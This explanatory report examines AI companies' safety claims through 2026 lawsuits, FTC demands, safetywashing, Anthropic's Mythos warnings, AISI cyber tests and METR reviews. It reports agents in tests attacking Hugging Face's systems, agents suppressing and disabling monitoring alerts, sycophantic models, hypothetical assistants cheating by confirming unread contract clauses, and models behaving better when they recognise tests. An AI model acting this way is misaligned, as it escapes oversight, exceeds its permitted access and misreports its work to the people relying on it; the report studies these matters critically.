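*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenage users spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures measure use rather than harm, and the average could conceal a small group of very heavy users. If 98% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day and the other 2% spent four hours, the average would be 14.6 minutes. Similarly, a teenager counted in the first figure for using ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it at night.

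### California and the assurances about testing

California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November 2026, is mainly about how OpenAI tests unreleased models. In July, OpenAI's experimental agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

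Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. He also cites assurances of strong monitoring and secure research environments. He calls these statements misleading and alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, went ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate, and ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before the attack. The complaint notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

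The complaint's introduction paraphrases OpenAI's assurances without quoting them, and the exact wording will matter if the case depends on deception. A company that missed one attack could still truthfully say "We monitor our tests," but it could not truthfully say "we monitor every test at all times" if nobody was watching this one.

According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure comes without a total number of tests. Eighty incidents would be far more alarming in a thousand tests than in ten million, although even one could be serious. It is also unclear what OpenAI counted as losing control, which could mean anything from a brief departure from instructions to an attack on another company.

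The 80 incidents don't necessarily contradict the assurance of constant oversight. If OpenAI's staff noticed and stopped them all, oversight was working, though the agents plainly weren't under strict control. If outsiders reported many of them, OpenAI has a much bigger problem. It would be useful to know how many incidents OpenAI discovered on its own, and how quickly. Bonta accuses the company of refusing to give his office detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

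California is suing under its general Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community. The complaint's caption does not list SB 53, the state's newer law against misleading statements about catastrophic AI risk. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. At that rate, 400 violations would equal SB 53's maximum of $1 million, and the Unfair Competition Law also lets the state ask for restitution and a change in practices. The attack also caused no reported deaths, so it does not fit easily under a law about catastrophes.

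When OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, it called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that a spokesperson responded to the lawsuit by telling the Associated Press that California appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. The company says that since the attack, it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

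These steps are relevant to whether OpenAI is safer now, but they don't answer the charge that its earlier statements were untrue. The argument that all laboratories have the problem may even hurt OpenAI here, because a company that knows agents are hard to control has less excuse for telling the public that it strictly controls them.

California also faces a difficulty, because its lawsuit may encourage other companies to publish less, as SB 53's ban on misleading statements may. According to Boone, Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own publications. In early October the company disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta could answer that he is suing over reassuring statements, not candid ones, and that he also objects to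 OpenAI's silence. A company that had never promised strict control would risk less by admitting that it had lost control.

### What the FTC has asked for

The FTC is examining similar questions at the federal level. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) confirmed in October that the agency had sent both companies legal demands for information, as part of an investigation it began in the summer into possible consumer protection violations. Receiving such a demand does not mean a company has been accused of breaking the law.

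The demands run to more than 50 pages each, according to an Axios report that Zweifel-Keegan quotes. The FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. This combination suggests that the agency might build a deception case by comparing what a company knew with what it was telling the public at the time. For example, if a company published the claim "rigorously tested" days after its engineers recorded a serious failure, the FTC would want to know whether anyone had noticed the conflict.

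The FTC had investigated OpenAI before. In July 2023 *The Washington Post* published a 20-page FTC demand to the company that focused on its handling of personal data and on false statements ChatGPT had made about real people. The new demands are longer, go to two companies and cover how they test their models. The FTC has not announced a deception case against OpenAI from either investigation, and an investigation can end without one.

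A launch post written by marketing staff may now end up in the same file as that week's incident log, so the person approving the post needs to know what is in the log.

### Launch dates and testing time

A company usually announces a launch date, or commits to one internally, before its safety staff have finished. The best-documented example is GPT-4o in May 2024. Meyer's unnamed sources said the safety testing took nine days. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch forward to the day before a competing release from Google, then did a one-week evaluation. Florida and Meyer's sources may be counting the start and end of the work differently.

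The Florida Attorney General also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. One employee complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI's preparedness team later acknowledged that the testing had been "squeezed". OpenAI told *The Washington Post* in 2024 that it had not cut corners on safety.

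Both accounts could be partly right, because staff can finish every test on a list in a week if the list is short enough. A short deadline mainly reduces the chance of finding rare problems. Suppose testers can review 500 conversations a day, and a chatbot gives a seriously harmful answer in one conversation out of 10,000. After nine days and 4,500 conversations, there is a 64% chance that they have seen no seriously harmful answers. After 60 days and 30,000 conversations, that chance falls to 5%. If the public then has ten million conversations a day with the chatbot, about 1,000 of them will include a seriously harmful answer.

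Testers can improve these odds by concentrating on risky subjects instead of sampling at random, and companies do. This helps only with dangers they have thought of, and it doesn't help with harm that builds up slowly. Florida cites an MIT Media Lab study that followed ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that those who spent more time with it each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on chatbots. The study may not show that ChatGPT caused the loneliness, since lonely people may use it more. But nine days of testing could not detect an effect that takes four weeks to appear.

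Extra testing time before launch would not have caught every problem with GPT-4o. OpenAI updated the model almost a year after launch, and in April 2025 it admitted that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". A company that tests a model thoroughly before launch needs to test it again when it changes the model, but an update attracts less attention from the press and probably from executives.

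Later evidence about time pressure is less specific than the GPT-4o figures. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states accuse OpenAI of rushing from one model to the next without enough safety testing, and Florida's complaint notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. At that pace, a four-week study of one model would end at about the time its successor appeared. Rapid releases make it harder to claim that anybody has studied the long-term effects of the current model, but they don't prove that testing was inadequate, because companies can reuse tests and may change little between versions.

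The California case raises a problem that hardly arose in 2024, which is that models can do harm while they are being tested. More testing before release is normally the cautious choice, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a test. A company's claim that it tests its models for months is therefore reassuring only if the tests are secure.

### Safetywashing

A company can present an improvement in general ability as progress on safety. Researchers call this safetywashing. A company can do this without reporting a false number, and may not realise it is doing it.

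Suppose Tarnwick launches a new model that scores 85 on a quiz about avoiding harmful legal advice, up from 70, and announces that its safety work is producing results. The new model also scores 80 on a general reasoning test, up from 60. If other companies' models usually gain three points on the safety quiz for every four they gain in reasoning, then the reasoning gain alone would predict the full 15-point rise, and Tarnwick's safety work may have contributed nothing.

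*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied this reasoning to real benchmarks. The researchers combined several ability tests into one score for each of dozens of models, then measured how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks followed it closely, and also rose with the computing power used to train the model. Reporting such a benchmark as evidence of safety work is misleading, like crediting a school's teaching for results that mostly reflect which pupils it admits.

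If a more capable model is less likely to recommend a harmful combination of drugs, patients benefit whether or not anyone worked on safety. That is a good reason to report the improvement, but not to call it the result of safety work, because some dangers grow with ability. A model that is better at answering medical questions may also be better at breaking into computer systems, and a safety score built mainly from medical questions would rise while the danger of break-ins increased.

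A company can run this check fairly simply by comparing the new model with others of similar general ability, its own or a competitor's, and reporting whether the new one does better on the safety test. It can also favour safety tests on which scores don't automatically rise with general ability. The language models described at the start, which researchers adjusted to sound warmer, made many more errors while their benchmark scores barely changed. A test for those errors would have shown buyers a problem that the usual scores did not.

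### What an outside comparison can show

A safety claim is more credible when outsiders can measure the same thing across several companies. Suppose a testing firm runs the same 25 scenarios 20 times each on Tarnwick's assistant and three rival products. It counts how often each product cheats, for example by confirming that a contract contains a clause without reading the contract.

| Product in the invented test | Share of 500 runs in which it cheated |
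|---|---|
| Tarnwick's assistant | 1% |
| Rival A's assistant | 4% |
| Rival B's premium assistant | 8% |
| Rival B's basic assistant | 60% |

A table like this has an advantage over a launch post because one tester treated all the products alike and published the unflattering results with the good ones. Rival B's two rows show why a claim about a company's products in general is nearly useless, since the cheating rate of its basic assistant is seven and a half times that of its premium one.

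The comparison has limits that marketing material might omit. Twenty-five scenarios are a small sample of the work that law firms do, however often the firm repeats them, and a different set could change the order, particularly among the top three. The testing firm chose the scenarios and decided what counted as cheating. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real work. The firm also has a commercial interest in publicity, which a ranking that embarrasses large companies is likely to bring. The table may also be open to safetywashing. If Rival B's premium assistant runs on a more capable model, part of its lead over the basic one could come from being better able to finish the task honestly.

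Tarnwick could truthfully advertise that its assistant cheated least of the four products in that test. Calling it "the safest contract assistant" would go well beyond the evidence, since an assistant that never cheats could still leak a client's files. The result also comes from an outside test, while California's allegations against OpenAI concern how the company ran its own tests. A product could deserve first place in such a table even if its maker had misled the public about its own testing.

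## Warnings of danger: disclosure or promotion

AI companies also tell the public that their technology is dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and let only selected organisations use it, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called this marketing. The announcement could have been both a sincere warning and good marketing, because a warning about what a model can do is also a claim about its capability. If Tarnwick announced that criminals could use its contract assistant to find loopholes that lawyers miss, some law firms would worry and others would want to buy it.

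### The argument over motives

In an October 2025 essay, Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its policy work, called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to 404 Media. He argued that AI companies should be open about what they are building and listen to people's concerns.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House on AI, responded on X by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

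Regulatory capture means that a company or industry gets rules that serve its own interests. Suppose a new safety rule costs every AI developer $2 million a year. That is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 20% for a start-up that earns $10 million, so the larger company might welcome the rule, and frightening lawmakers would help to get it passed. But California's SB 53 doesn't fit this pattern well, because it puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Sacks has a better case about the number of state laws, since a start-up that sells nationwide may have to pay a lawyer to learn which of them exempt it.

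In April 2026, two weeks after the Mythos announcement, Sam Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that it was "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared it to announcing "we have built a bomb" and then selling people "a bomb shelter for $100 million". Altman also suggested that some people in the industry use safety to justify keeping AI in the hands of a small group, and said that OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

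Anthropic's leaders say they are describing a real danger. Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also rebutted the accusation and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance. Hoffman, the investor who co-founded LinkedIn, sided with Anthropic.

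When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it argued that "the same capabilities that make AI models dangerous in the wrong hands" also make them invaluable for finding and fixing flaws. On this view, a company that finds such capabilities should warn the people at risk and give them time to prepare, even if it loses sales. Some outsiders agreed, including the programmer Willison (2026), who titled his post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

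Other critics think companies say too little about danger. Warnings may lead customers to delay purchases and regulators to intervene, so anyone whose success depends on a launch has a reason to prefer softer wording. The former OpenAI economist Tom Cunningham reportedly complained of a similar tension between rigorous research and advocacy for the company. The consultant Brinsa (2026) makes a related complaint about Anthropic in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. He is troubled most by how little of the company's evidence outsiders see, and how late they see it.

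Everyone in this argument has interests too. Altman competes with Anthropic, and OpenAI has issued warnings of its own, including the one about criminal advice in its GPT-4 report. Altman asked the public to lower the temperature on AI after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at his house and threatened to kill everyone at OpenAI's headquarters. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asks in response who "turned it up in the first place." (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) The attack suggests that public fear of AI can put the people who run these companies in serious danger, though it doesn't show whose warnings, if anyone's, influenced the attacker.

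### What each explanation predicts

Nobody outside a company can observe its motives, but the three explanations lead to different expectations about what it will do.

| | If warnings are promotion | If warnings are sincere disclosure | If companies play risk down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears the warning | Journalists, customers and lawmakers | Whoever can reduce the danger, even if nobody else notices | Readers of long technical documents |
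| Whether the company holds back sales | Briefly, or in a way that adds prestige | Yes, at a real cost, until the danger falls | No |
| Whether outsiders may check | Only where the result will impress | Yes, and they may publish unwelcome findings | Within limits that the company sets |
| What happens to the message near a launch | It gets louder | It stays the same | It gets softer |

Some behaviour has more than one plausible explanation. Restricting a product reduces sales, but scarcity can also make the product more desirable. A warning can be both accurate and promotional, so a test that confirms it doesn't show why the company issued it. The strongest evidence of motive is behaviour that reduces sales or makes the product less desirable when the company had an easy alternative.

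### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos Preview

Anthropic said on 7 April 2026 that it had used Mythos Preview over a few weeks to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's developers didn't know about. Many were critical, and they affected every major operating system and web browser. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026), the company's researchers called this a watershed moment. Earlier models could often spot a flaw but rarely exploit it, whereas Mythos Preview could do both with no human help after the first prompt.

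Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), summarising Anthropic's technical post, reports that the model found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and wrote an attack that gave complete control of the computer to someone who had not logged in. Anthropic also said that the model could write in hours an attack that might take an expert weeks, and that all the attacks it described worked on systems with every defence switched on.

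The same summary gives one measure of the quality of the findings. People who reviewed 198 of the model's reports agreed with its severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. This is a good result, but 198 reports are at most a tenth of the "thousands", and a reader would need to know who chose them and how. If Anthropic picked them at random, the agreement rate should hold for the rest, but if it started with the most obviously serious flaws, the rate for the rest may be lower.

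Anthropic had a good reason not to publish the other reports. Publicly describing a flaw before the software's developers have fixed it shows criminals where to attack, so security researchers normally report it in private and wait for a fix. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether a claim of thousands of flaws is accurate or exaggerated. The evidence should emerge as developers release their fixes, long after the press has covered the claim.

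### What the British government's testers found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, got early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that AISI had been running the same kinds of cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare the model with earlier ones on equal terms. AISI's job was to measure the model's ability, and it took no position on Anthropic's motives.

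AISI used two sorts of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In the longer test, called "The Last Ones", the model has to take over an imitation corporate network in 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. AppSec Adventures' summary, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), gives the main results:

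- Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.
- It took over the whole network in three attempts out of ten, which no earlier model had done.
- It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up over previous frontier models" when performance was already improving quickly. This supports Anthropic's warning, though in milder language than Anthropic's "watershed". The workplace-technology site UC Today points out that Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of the easier "Apprentice" tasks, about as many as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Its advantage was in sustaining long attacks, which a headline calling it better at hacking in general would have missed.

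AISI's test also leaves Anthropic's boldest claim unconfirmed. According to daily.dev, Anthropic said its model had defeated fully defended systems, while AISI cautioned that its own results apply to weakly defended ones.

In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed "The Last Ones" in six attempts out of ten. ARY News reported this under the headline *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three to six is weak evidence by itself. A model that succeeded 45% of the time would complete three or fewer attempts out of ten in about a quarter of such tests, and six or more in about another quarter. AISI had better evidence from a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which the new version completed in three attempts out of ten and no model had completed before. The new version also did better than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released the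 month before.

Anthropic let a competent outsider test the model, and the outsider published a result that partly undercut the announcement. This fits the disclosure explanation, but it also fits the promotion explanation if Anthropic expected to do well, which it presumably did. Granting access would be stronger evidence about Anthropic's motives if it had expected a bad result.

### Who got access, and what it cost Anthropic

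Anthropic gave the model to the partners in Project Glasswing, which it presented as an urgent effort to use these abilities for defence. According to a copy of the announcement on the link blog skybrian-links, it also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

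The $4 million is money that Anthropic gives away, while the credits cost it only the computing power that the partners use, which may be much less than the list price. "Up to" also means that the total could be smaller. Credits also work like free samples, since an engineer who spends three months checking code with Mythos Preview may want to keep it. If Altman's joke about a $100 million bomb shelter referred to these credits, it had the payment going the wrong way, but free credits can still attract customers.

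In the same announcement, Anthropic called the model "our most capable yet for coding and agentic tasks" and said it would charge participants $25 for every million tokens (fragments of text) the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. The warning and the sales pitch rested on the same evidence. Anthropic argued that the model was good at breaking software because it was good at understanding and changing software, which is also what companies that employ programmers want from a model.

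AISI's results are good evidence that Anthropic didn't invent the danger. But an honest warning could have left out the comparison with Anthropic's other products or put the price on another page. Someone approving such a text can ask which sentences would remain if the company had nothing to sell. Here, Anthropic would keep the instruction to fix vulnerable software but probably cut the phrase "our most capable yet".

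Anthropic gave up whatever it could have earned by selling the model to everyone in April. A company that always played down risk would have kept quiet about the model's hacking ability and put it on general sale. The restriction is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic does not always play down risk. How strongly it suggests sincerity depends on how long it lasted and what changed in the meantime. By June the company was offering Claude Fable 5, its most powerful model, to customers around the world. The delay served its purpose if developers had fixed most of the critical flaws by then, but it would look more like an exclusive preview before a launch if they had fixed few.

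Tarnwick could run an experiment to test whether warnings increase its sales. It could send half of its prospective customers an ordinary launch email and the other half the same email with a sentence about how dangerous the assistant would be in the wrong hands, then count the contracts each group signed. If 10% of firms bought after the ordinary email, Tarnwick would need about 1,800 firms in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 13%. Anthropic could hardly do this with Mythos Preview, because newspapers carried the warning to everybody at once. Even a clear rise in sales would not show that a company meant its warning as promotion, since a sincere warning can also help sell a product that its maker is trying to restrict.

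### The withdrawal of June 2026

Shortly before the June launch of Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, the Anthropic Institute published a report about AI that improves itself, which Tom's Hardware summarised in *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. The institute warned that Anthropic's own path could eventually leave humans unable to control AI, and argued that the world should keep the option of slowing or pausing development. It also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase.

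That percentage worries people who fear self-improving AI and impresses buyers of coding tools. The timing is consistent with promotion, which should increase near a launch, and with sincere concern, but not with a company softening its message to protect the launch.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which it can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm called the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented.

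Anthropic disabled both models rather than blocking some countries, probably because the letter restricted access by foreigners, and a company that sells over the internet can't easily tell which of its users are foreign nationals. Officials later allowed a release to certain trusted partners. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that the department lifted the controls on 30 June. By 1 July, customers around the world could use Fable 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as "a fragile truce".

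Thomas and colleagues link the order to concerns that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other government agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The decision came from one department, so it is a poor guide to how the whole government weighs such warnings.

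Anthropic had spent two months publicising how well Mythos could break into computers. Its warnings are a plausible but unproven cause of the order, because the government could have reached the same conclusion from its own tests. If the warnings contributed, they led to Anthropic losing about two and a half weeks of sales of its two best models, as well as customers' confidence that those models would stay available.

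The episode fits Sacks's theory poorly. A company that uses fear to capture its regulators hopes for rules that burden its competitors, and this order applied to Anthropic alone. Sacks could correctly answer that a strategy can backfire, but then his theory fits both outcomes and explains neither very well. Altman's theory fits better, because the government had treated Anthropic's products as sensitive enough for export controls, and few advertisements could convey a model's power as well.

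The withdrawal isn't good evidence of Anthropic's sincerity either, because Anthropic did not choose it. The April restriction is better evidence of its motives, although it probably cost the company less per day.

### What the August risk report left out

Anthropic publishes regular risk reports that include its estimate of how likely its models are to cause severe harm. In August it raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model apparently more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it, but was not slowing development broadly.

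Anthropic gave up sales by withholding "Model 2", but this wouldn't remove the danger it was now warning about most, AI that speeds up the development of more powerful AI. A model used only inside the company can still do that. In the same report, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Anthropic had made a twofold speedup a threshold in its safety framework. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

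METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read the private version of the August report. According to passages quoted by Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

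Suppose Tarnwick had promised to alert customers if its assistant's error rate reached 2%, then measured 1.97% and announced "not yet 2%". The statement would be accurate but misleading, because such measurements aren't precise enough to distinguish the two numbers. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high is a fair argument for treating the threshold as not yet crossed, but it doesn't justify leaving the public unaware that the company thought it might already have crossed it.

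METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its finding of low risk from automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. METR also faulted the company for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

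Anthropic's public warnings were getting stronger during this period. In September, a month after the report, Amodei warned that AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its successors, and urged all developers to slow down. His general argument was therefore more alarming than the document that compared Anthropic's models with the company's own threshold. This contrast best supports the idea that commercial interests make companies play down risk. A call for everyone to slow down commits Anthropic to nothing until others agree, but admitting that it has crossed its own threshold could immediately bring obligations and awkward questions.

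### METR's estimate and the redactions

METR then studied the speed of Anthropic's research directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

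Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, whose results people can grade clearly, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was a combined score from many benchmarks, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Uncertainty in the models' scores gives a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

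METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. On the simplest reading, the rate without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. A less careful company could have advertised "12 times faster", even though a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for the model to train.

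The press shortened METR's finding too. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported in its summary line that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. The line omits the wide range and the limit to well-specified tasks, and it changes the period of comparison.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought the published evidence showed that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic wrote in its share registration document that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

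Readers can't check METR's conclusion properly, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, conceded that the cuts make it harder for outsiders to verify METR's findings, but defended them on the same grounds and because the information has commercial value.

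This is a stronger reason for secrecy than most companies have. If Amodei is right that the whole industry should slow down, publishing methods for going faster would be irresponsible. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, so outsiders again can't tell whether Anthropic made a particular redaction for safety or commercial reasons. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the obstacles that might stop research from speeding up further. Readers need that analysis most to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

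The terms gave METR some protection. It could disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether a conclusion depended significantly on hidden evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An earlier review had weaker terms on paper, because Anthropic could have vetoed it altogether, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The company made no redactions to that review and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they had seen only the risk report. Anthropic removed much more from the later review, for which METR had seen more material.

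METR's access would be hard to explain if Anthropic's warnings were mainly promotion. The company let outsiders publish that its report had understated the acceleration while it was preparing to sell shares. An advertiser might like the headline "twice as fast", but not the finding that went with it. However, Anthropic still controlled the evidence, as a company that plays down risk would want to, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

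Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted parts. Lawmakers could then read the full version in private and judge whether the evidence justifies the warning, without revealing the details to Anthropic's competitors.

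## What investors are told

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In November it told investors, in an amendment to the S-1 it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that it had met its threshold for such a doubling. A misleading sentence can cost a company far more in an S-1 than in a launch post, so companies have a strong reason to word the two differently.

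### One sentence, three kinds of liability

Suppose Tarnwick states in three places that its assistant "finds the termination clause in 99 contracts out of 100", when the true figure is 90.

| Where Tarnwick makes the claim | Who might act | What they would mainly have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Its launch post | The FTC, states, customers or rivals | The claim misleads buyers of the assistant in a way that matters to them |
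| A pitch to private investors | The investors, the SEC or prosecutors | The claim matters to investors and, for fraud, Tarnwick knew it was false or was reckless |
| The S-1 | People who bought shares in the offering | The S-1 contained a material misstatement or omission |

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. That includes some facts customers may ignore, such as whether Tarnwick's underlying model could help somebody make a weapon, because a disaster could ruin the company. Securities law is therefore better suited to false statements about catastrophic risk than a test based on consumers' choices, although it compensates shareholders rather than the disaster's victims.

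Tarnwick could owe money to buyers in the offering even if the 99% came from an engineer's honest mistake, because they don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. Its directors and the banks selling the shares can defend themselves by proving that they investigated carefully, but Tarnwick generally can't use that defense.

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If a misleading S-1 caused shares sold in an offering of that size to fall 10% below the offer price, the buyers would lose about $8.1 billion. The company could reduce the damages it owed by proving that something else caused the fall. By comparison, the largest penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million.

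The SEC reviews an S-1 but does not certify that it is accurate or adequate. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus" and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

### Forecasts without the usual protection

Since 1995 a "safe harbour" has protected listed companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. A company usually qualifies by labelling the statement as forward-looking and adding meaningful warnings about what could make it untrue. But the U.S. Code excludes any forward-looking statement "made in connection with an initial public offering". If Tarnwick forecast in its S-1 that its assistant would match a junior lawyer by 2028, the safe harbour would not apply, though it could cover the same forecast in an annual report a year after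 listing.

A company going public can fall back on the judge-made doctrine of "bespeaks caution". According to Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), the company generally needs sufficient cautionary language and must not intend to deceive investors, though courts differ on the details. This is one reason S-1s contain so many warnings.

Rose, a law professor, argued in a letter to the SEC that the exclusion prevents nearly all public disclosure of managers' projections in IPOs and harms reasonable investors. The argument for the exclusion is that investors in a newly listed company have few past forecasts to judge it by. Both points apply strongly to AI companies, whose value depends on what future models will be able to do. If lawyers take the forecasts out of the S-1, investors may rely on the chief executive's interviews instead.

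### When "may" is misleading

An S-1 must include a section on risk factors, the main things that could go wrong for the business. Companies usually write these warnings with "may" or "could". If Tarnwick's assistant had already leaked client files, the sentence "our assistant may leak client files" would still be true, because it might leak more. But most readers would assume that no leak had happened yet.

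Facebook's shareholders sued because the company had warned that people could misuse its users' data when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let that part of the lawsuit continue. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. A company doesn't necessarily have to disclose every past failure, because a small leak that it fixed within an hour may not be material to investors.

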